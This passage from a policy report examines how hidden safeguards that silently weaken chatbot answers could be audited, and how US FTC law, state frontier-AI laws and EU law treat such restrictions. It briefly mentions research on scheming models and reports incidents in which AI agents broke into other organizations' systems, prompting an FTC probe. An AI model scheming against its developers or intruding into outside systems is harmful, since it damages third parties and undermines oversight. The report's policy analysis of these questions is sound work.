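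AVERI's work is the closest to an ordinary audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third parties to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and to judge their practices against relevant standards. They argue that an audit should examine the whole organization, not only its released products. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can give. The Decoder reports that the lowest level roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing, while the highest would be strong enough to support a treaty. A developer's claim that it notifies users of every fallback could qualify as a safety claim, but a claim that its classifier rarely bothers biologists is about service quality, and an auditor concerned with catastrophic risk could reasonably leave it out.

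Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions), published principles on September 30, 2026 that describe a framework "centered on claim-based, publicly reported assessments". That approach would suit restrictions well, because each promise to users can become a claim with evidence for and against it. The next day, however, Apollo applied it to scheming, with four claims that a developer would need to support. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine a model's training data, the rewards used in training, and versions of the model saved during training. The purpose is to find scheming, but the same records could show that a developer had deliberately limited a model's abilities.

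OpenAI's documents discuss outside testing more than audits. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers tests of capabilities and safeguards, and treats them as extra evidence for the company's claims. In an earlier post, OpenAI described outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation" and explained the confidentiality and publication terms that apply to them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's own findings about dangerous capabilities and the measures that limit them. The evaluator SecureBio already tests how well biology safeguards work.

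Most of this work tests whether safeguards stop dangerous requests. An audit of restrictions has to give equal attention to whether safeguards also stop harmless ones, as some newer benchmarks already do.

The proposals make a good case that evaluators need deep access and control over their own reports, but their agreement is less independent than it might appear, because some of the same people wrote or signed them. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote both the GovAI paper and the AVERI paper, and both signed the letter, as did Brundage.

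### Who pays the auditor?

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models for dangerous behavior and test their safeguards. Of the current arrangements, this is the closest to an audit of restrictions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the tests will check for mistaken blocks or missing notices, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

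According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic said it was doing this because the work is urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

An audit can still be useful when the audited company pays for it directly, as companies do with financial audits. The letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, published on the same day as the Accenture announcement, rules out payment that depends on the findings and "other significant commercial business" between the evaluator and the company it evaluates. A fixed fee could meet the first condition, but the second is harder for a consultancy that earns money by helping companies and governments adopt AI. Accenture would fail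 it if it has significant business with Anthropic beyond the evaluations, and even without such business it might be reluctant to annoy the maker of a product its clients use. Publishing a list of all contracts between the two companies would let outsiders judge Accenture's independence.

ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to name other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers. With several clients, Accenture could compare their error rates, which would be very useful. It would also know confidential details of competitors' safeguards, so it would have to keep its teams for different clients apart.

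METR, by contrast, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it was discussing with Anthropic an embedded evaluation role that METR would fund itself. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked, studied or lived with people at the leading companies. Evaluators can manage some of these ties by disclosing them and keeping conflicted staff off the work. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

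An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They asked for a more complete set of transcripts after finding limitations in the first. OpenAI agreed to extend their planned two days at its offices to six. But the terms let OpenAI remove any nonpublic information from the published report, apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood Research did publish a detailed account, including the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions, so OpenAI evidently didn't use this power to suppress everything awkward, though another company might.

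That investigation also shows how expensive independent work can be. It covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages the agents had posted on a shared board. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, which cost about $400,000. An audit of a popular chatbot's restrictions could sample its records instead of processing them all, but a nonprofit that refuses industry money would still struggle to pay for experts in many subjects and languages.

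AVERI is seeking money from a mix of sources and had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal by January 2026, according to The Decoder. The total included donations from employees of leading AI companies, whom Brundage described as "people who know where the bodies are buried" who wanted more accountability. A donation from an employee is different from one by the company, but an employee who owns shares still has a stake in what an auditor finds.

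A pooled fund with some board members from outside the industry would be the best way to pay for audits of restrictions on competitors. An auditor paid only by Anthropic has a reason to excuse Anthropic's treatment of its rivals, and one paid by those rivals has a reason to condemn it. Neither incentive would be very strong if every large developer paid into the fund in proportion to its revenue, and none could choose the auditor or withdraw its money after a bad report. The board would still need outside members because all the companies would benefit from a lenient auditor.

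Long contracts bring a different risk, because an evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for years may come to see its problems from the company's point of view. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assignments, having their colleagues outside the company review their findings, and setting a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a company she has assessed or one of its competitors. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised.

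### When to check, and what to publish

An auditor can finish some of the checks before a model's public release, early enough to prevent harm, but others need real customers. The table shows when each check would first be useful and what the auditor could publish.

| Claim | Main evidence | When an auditor could check it | What she could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of restrictions is complete | Settings, change records, training records, staff interviews | During a limited preview, then after every significant change | The number and general type of unlisted restrictions, and whether the company has now disclosed them |
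| Every intervention produces a notice | Intervention and notice logs, billing records, test requests | With test requests before release, and with real records from the first week afterward | The upper bound on missing notices for each service, and how she checked the log |
| Error rates are as stated | Samples that experts have judged, classifier thresholds, translated test questions | A rough estimate before release, and a reliable one after several weeks of ordinary use | Mistaken blocks by subject and language, with the definition of a mistake |
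| Unrelated work is unaffected | Paired runs with the safeguard on and off | Before general release, while the company can still change its plans | The size of any loss and the broad type of task |
| Competitors are treated by the published rule | Account settings, access decisions, repeated requests | Once trusted access begins, and again after general release | Whether decisions changed with the account, and whether the rule allowed it |

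An auditor who reports quarterly would need to collect evidence more often than that. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5, if she waited until the end of a quarter, she would find detailed records for only about the last third of it. She should draw a small random sample every day, or have the company preserve one that she has chosen. After a suspension like the one in June, she should also check any new safeguards before the model returns.

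Publishing how often a safeguard wrongly blocks people gives an attacker little help, but publishing how often dangerous questions get through is riskier, especially if the figures are broken down by subject, because they could show an attacker which safeguard is weakest. The auditor could give those figures to the company immediately and publish a broad range once the company has fixed the problem. The auditor should also combine very small groups, since a figure for Icelandic virologists might describe one person.

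Readers need to know how much the auditor could see. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists the information to include with an evaluation: who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the resources she had access to, how she protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. For an audit of restrictions, the section on access should state whether she saw the full log, only a sample the company had selected, or a summary. A finding of zero missing notices is much stronger evidence if she saw the full log than if she saw only a selected sample or a summary.

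Companies will want to remove some material before publication, and what they can remove will depend on how the agreement words that right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a company be allowed to remove commercially sensitive information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable. A high error rate in the safeguard against rivals might be both unfavorable and commercially sensitive, so the company might still be able to remove it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Charnock and colleagues would also have the evaluator state whether any redaction affects her conclusions. For restrictions, the agreement could also list figures that the company can never remove, starting with the rates of missing notices and mistaken blocks.

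Some companies may ask for an exit clause that would let them block publication of an audit's findings. Charnock and colleagues see some value in this for persuading reluctant companies to take part, but acknowledge that the public might then learn only that an assessment had happened. An exit clause would be particularly unsuitable for an audit of restrictions, because the company could advertise that it had invited auditors in while hiding what they found about its notices.

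Legal risk gives companies another reason to be cautious about audits. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A customer who sued over deliberately weakened answers could seek an auditor's records in the same way. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators notify the company of such demands where the law allows and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. This would protect the details of a classifier while still letting the court learn that the company had failed to send promised notices.

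## Which laws require disclosure or audit of restrictions?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union clearly requires a company to tell chatbot users when a safeguard has blocked or weakened an answer. The newest laws mostly concern how developers manage the risk of disasters, so regulators will usually worry about safeguards that are too weak. A user whose harmless request triggered a safeguard may get more help from older rules against misleading customers.

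### Deception under US federal law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, including AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used the same three-part test for deception since 1983. According to Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, those consumers are acting reasonably, and it is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about the product. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) adds that the FTC doesn't have to show that any particular person was deceived.

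The FTC can treat implied claims and half-truths as deceptive even if they mislead only a small share of customers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). The company's motive is irrelevant, and the FTC doesn't have to weigh the harm against any benefits. So a company can't defend a misleading statement about a safeguard by showing that the safeguard made its model less dangerous.

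### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes to apply this test to companies that steer their models' answers toward goals users don't know about. The agency published it on July 1 and accepted public comments until July 31. The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, directly or through their marketing, to give the best answer the technology allows. A company that secretly pursues another goal therefore probably deceives its customers, who may rely on answers that are worse by design.

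The FTC mostly had politics in mind here, although this sounds like a description of silent degradation. A December 2025 executive order had directed it to explain how Section 5 could override state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) announcement names Colorado's AI law as an example and refers to "undisclosed ideological objectives". The proposal's own examples include a model trained to correct "historical injustices" in its answers to factual questions and, closer to an ordinary restriction, a model that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users.

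The proposal doesn't target some safety restrictions. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC doesn't object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, and doesn't treat a model's ordinary mistakes as deception. A cybersecurity classifier would probably fall within the first exception. A classifier that blocks harmless toxicology questions as a safety margin is a harder case, and a safeguard against rival AI developers fits neither exception well.

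For everything else, the FTC would accept prominent disclosure. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a disclosure shown once and later moved to fine print probably would not be either. The further a practice departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the disclosure must be. The proposal could also affect companies that build on someone else's model, according to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption Of State AI* (2026). An app developer who receives a code showing that a weaker model has answered, and hides it from customers, might therefore be in trouble with the FTC too.

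### The objections

The proposal drew critics "on all sides of the political spectrum", according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The most detailed response came from three advocacy groups: Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026).

Their technical objection is that no unaltered model exists for the FTC to compare with a steered one. A language model is barely usable after its first stage of training, and developers have to make many choices about its behavior before it can answer questions well. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* similarly argues that engineers have to build in accuracy.

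The groups also argue that those choices are a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they select and arrange other people's posts. The groups think the same principle covers AI developers, and that the proposal would make the government a judge of truth. They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer about their ideology.

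They also found the evidence thin. The FTC says consumers have no reason to expect hidden goals, but cites no survey of what consumers expect. It cites data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. That reliance matters for harm, but the data don't show what people believe about how companies design their products.

The National Consumer Law Center objected in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats efforts to remove bias as making a system less accurate. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute warned in *Public Comment re* that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if the result still burdens expression. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* notes that the FTC has no test to separate an honest mistake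 from deliberate steering.

These are good objections to a general rule about accuracy, but they are much weaker against a rule that covers only silent degradation. When a safeguard switches on for particular requests, the obvious baseline is the same model with the safeguard off, so nobody has to decide what is true about history or politics. Investigators can distinguish a mistake from a deliberate change by looking at the company's settings and change records.

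The free speech objection is also weaker. The three groups accept that the government may sometimes require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", the standard set by the Supreme Court in *Zauderer* (1985). They object that the FTC would make companies characterize their own values. A message that Opus 4.8 answered a request because a classifier flagged it states a plain fact about a product. The groups suggest that laws requiring companies to publish standardized model cards or system prompts might survive a challenge, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about system prompts. They also acknowledge that courts have not settled how far *Zauderer* extends. Publishing system prompts would reveal instructions that weaken answers, but not steering vectors or extra trained weights that do the same.

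The FTC had not issued a final version of the statement by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as proposed. A final version would explain to companies how the FTC interprets Section 5, but it would not create new duties, and a court could disagree with the FTC's interpretation.

### The FTC investigation

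The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

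The security incidents that prompted the investigation involved models breaking into other organizations' systems, not users getting weaker answers. But a deception case over a hidden restriction would need the same documents, because investigators would have to compare what a company told customers with what its safeguards did. Nothing public indicates that the FTC is making this comparison.

On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. The case is about too little protection, and a company worried about similar suits might well add restrictions. If courts punished only missing safeguards, companies would have little legal reason to worry about blocking requests by mistake.

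### Was the hidden Fable 5 safeguard deceptive?

This is an analysis of how the FTC's test might apply, not a ruling. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard only on page 13 of the system card, while its launch announcement said Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback.

The case against Anthropic begins with that statement, which implied that a request was unrestricted if the user saw no notice. This was false for the requests that the hidden safeguard affected. The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it leaves, and under its 1983 policy, accurate information in the text may not correct a misleading headline. A passage in a separate technical document does even less to correct one. Under the 2026 proposal, the FTC would also expect a more prominent disclosure, because hardly anybody expects a company to deliberately weaken a paid product's answers.

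Anthropic could reply that its promise to inform users referred to three named kinds of safeguard, which did not include the hidden one. Its claim about performance could also have been true on average, since it expected the safeguard to affect very little traffic. And it disclosed the restriction on the first day, in a document that specialists read. When a practice mainly affects a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The group here is people who build AI models, and some of them found the passage within hours.

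That last reply is the best, but it does not fully answer the complaint. An engineer who had read page 13 still couldn't tell which answers the safeguard had weakened. Anthropic could respond that it had told her this would happen. The FTC could answer that a general warning doesn't excuse presenting a particular bad answer as the model's best effort. A court would probably find this the most difficult part of the case.

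Anthropic could also dispute that the omission was material, since most customers never asked about training large models and would presumably have bought access anyway. But everyone who chose Fable 5 believing that it would announce its restrictions relied on a false impression, whether or not the safeguard weakened their answers. Disclosure would clearly have affected the decision of engineers who bought access to help develop AI models.

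The case therefore looks weak for a subscriber who uses Fable 5 to write emails and fairly strong for an AI engineer who paid after reading the announcement. The claim about sessions without a fallback is the strongest part of the case. If Anthropic had added one sentence about the hidden safeguard beside that claim, most of the case would disappear, even with the same safeguard in place.

ChatGPT's menu let customers select GPT-4o, which was arguably a statement that GPT-4o would answer, but OpenAI rerouted some of their messages to another model. OpenAI had announced in advance that it would do this for messages showing acute distress. That announcement could count as a half-truth, because the system also rerouted milder emotional messages. OpenAI could reply that the substitute was no worse, but a misleading claim about a product can be material even if the product is no worse, and many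 of these customers were paying for GPT-4o's manner.

Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, but unfairness would be harder to prove than deception. The FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and, unlike in a deception case, that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. People can't avoid a restriction they can't see, which favors the FTC, but a company could present evidence that secrecy let it restrict fewer people.

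Even if the FTC wins a case, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It obtains an order to stop, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. These orders can last for 20 years, and in privacy cases they have required regular assessments by outside firms. The FTC could similarly require one company to have its notices audited, without any new law. Users can't sue under Section 5 themselves, but many states have consumer laws that let them bring similar claims.

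### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition does not cover smaller harms, such as a student getting a worse answer about toxins.

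One provision comes closer to covering restrictions on users. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report that includes any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. A ban on using the model to build weapons clearly qualifies. A classifier that affects all users' questions about chip design plausibly does too, but the phrase may refer only to restrictions in the terms of service. Tighter limits on accounts that a company considers risky are probably not "generally applicable".

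SB 53 also lets a developer include this report in a larger document, such as a system card. The passage on page 13 might therefore have fully satisfied SB 53, even though it looks inadequate under Section 5. A disclosure that satisfies one law doesn't protect a company under the other.

SB 53 could do more for users if companies put promises about notices into their frameworks. A large developer that promised in its framework to show users every fallback, and then hid some, would be violating the framework and therefore the law. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to make that promise, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving it in a blog post rather than adding it to the framework.

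New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 in requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report most incidents instead of California's 15 days. Neither law gives users a right to notice or appeal or requires an independent audit, although California's law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

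Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028. How much these audits help restricted users will depend on the standard auditors use. An audit against the company's own safety framework would cover notices to users about restrictions only if the framework mentioned them. If it didn't, an auditor could correctly report full compliance even while thousands of people got weakened answers.

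Two California bills concern auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and limited their ability to take jobs with companies they had audited. This addresses the conflict of interest that embedded evaluators face, but it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed private organizations that could certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer seeking that protection has a reason to block more requests, so a certifier that never checked for mistaken blocks could make them more common.

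### Could Congress override the state laws?

There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. That could affect the Illinois audits in particular.

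The bill's sponsors have since become more willing to let state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of the bill, which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. The full text was not yet public. The bill would also leave generally applicable law in place, which should preserve ordinary state consumer protection suits over hidden restrictions.

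Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* what AI policy they were likely to pursue. A short amendment to the FRONTIER Act requiring notice of silent degradation would help restricted users more than any of the state laws described above. No similar provision appears in the published accounts of the bill.

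### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, including the models behind the major chatbots, to keep technical documentation for regulators, publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. They must also give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A hidden safeguard is arguably a limitation, so a European company building an engineering tool on Fable 5 could claim that Anthropic had to tell it about the safeguard. The tool's users could not make the same claim, because the duty covers only businesses that build on the model.

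The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require them to say which model is answering or whether a safeguard has changed the answer.

The Act sets stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by Anthropic and OpenAI among others, describes one way to comply. Companies that follow its safety chapter send reports on their models and safeguards to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. They must also use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

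This provides accountability without much transparency, since the AI Office may learn a great deal that users never see. Companies need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risks. The reports also concern whether safeguards work against dangerous uses, so a company could describe a biology classifier in detail without counting the biologists it wrongly blocks.

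Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers with fines. It can also demand documents or get access to a model to evaluate it. It can appoint independent experts for this, and they could compare the same model with a safeguard on and off. But the Commission would need a reason connected to the Act's duties, such as an allegation that a provider had given businesses misleading documentation.

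### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has most of what a chatbot user facing restrictions would want, but it was written for social media and other online services. Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to give clear and specific reasons when it restricts that content for being illegal or against its rules. The company must identify the facts and the rule it relied on, say whether it used automated tools, and explain how to contest the decision.

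Article 17 also covers demotion, so a platform can't lawfully shadowban an ordinary user without telling her. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled against X, formerly Twitter, for restricting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without properly explaining why. The article exempts deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, because a notice would help spammers adjust. European lawmakers therefore faced the same security argument that Anthropic made for its hidden safeguard, but they withheld notice only from a narrow class of abusers.

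Other articles require online platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and platforms can't leave decisions on those complaints entirely to automated systems. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body. Providers must also report publicly on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest services must pay for an independent audit every year. If the microbiology teacher had these rights against a chatbot, she would get a reason for the block, a review by a person and a published error rate.

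Whether she has them depends on what kind of service the chatbot is. The DSA applies to some chatbots as parts of larger services. X, for example, is a designated very large platform, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had introduced its chatbot, Grok. But that case concerns the risks of the content Grok produced and doesn't establish that Grok must give reasons for a refusal.

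A standalone chatbot fits the DSA's categories poorly. Article 17 protects information that users provide and a company stores for them. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's model, so weakening it restricts the company's own output. The teacher could argue that the service stores her question and lecture notes, and that sending them to a weaker model suspends part of the service because of what they contain. The argument is reasonable, but it stretches a rule written for posts and videos. The argument would be much stronger if the company had removed a custom chatbot that she had published for her students.

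The other possible route is to regulate ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is above the 45 million threshold for the strictest rules, but those rules apply only once the Commission has designated a service. A designated search engine must undergo yearly audits and assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. An auditor could treat widespread mistaken refusals as such a risk. But the rules on giving users reasons for individual decisions and handling their complaints apply to hosting services and online platforms, not to search engines as such. Designating ChatGPT's search feature would therefore give outsiders better evidence about its restrictions, but it would not give the teacher a right to appeal one.

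### What each law requires

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation in California (about 26 minutes of revenue), $600 million under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and $1.2 billion under the DSA. The table lists the duties relevant to restrictions. Its DSA column applies to a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot falls into one of that law's categories.

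| Duty | FTC Act, Section 5 | State frontier AI laws | EU AI Act | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the user | Only where silence would mislead | None in California or New York | That the user is dealing with AI, but not that a restriction applied | Specific reasons for restricting users' content, from hosting services |
| Public report | None | Safety framework in both states; California also requires a report listing general restrictions on use | Summary of training content; signatories of the code publish some risk summaries | Regular reports on moderation, with error indicators |
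| Appeal | None | None in California or New York | None for users, though businesses building on a model can complain to the AI Office | Free complaint to the platform, then an independent dispute body |
| Independent audit | Only if an order against a company requires it | Illinois, every year from 2028 | None, though signatories of the code generally use outside evaluators | Every year for designated platforms and search engines |
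| Penalty | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York, up to $1 million at first and $3 million for repeats | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
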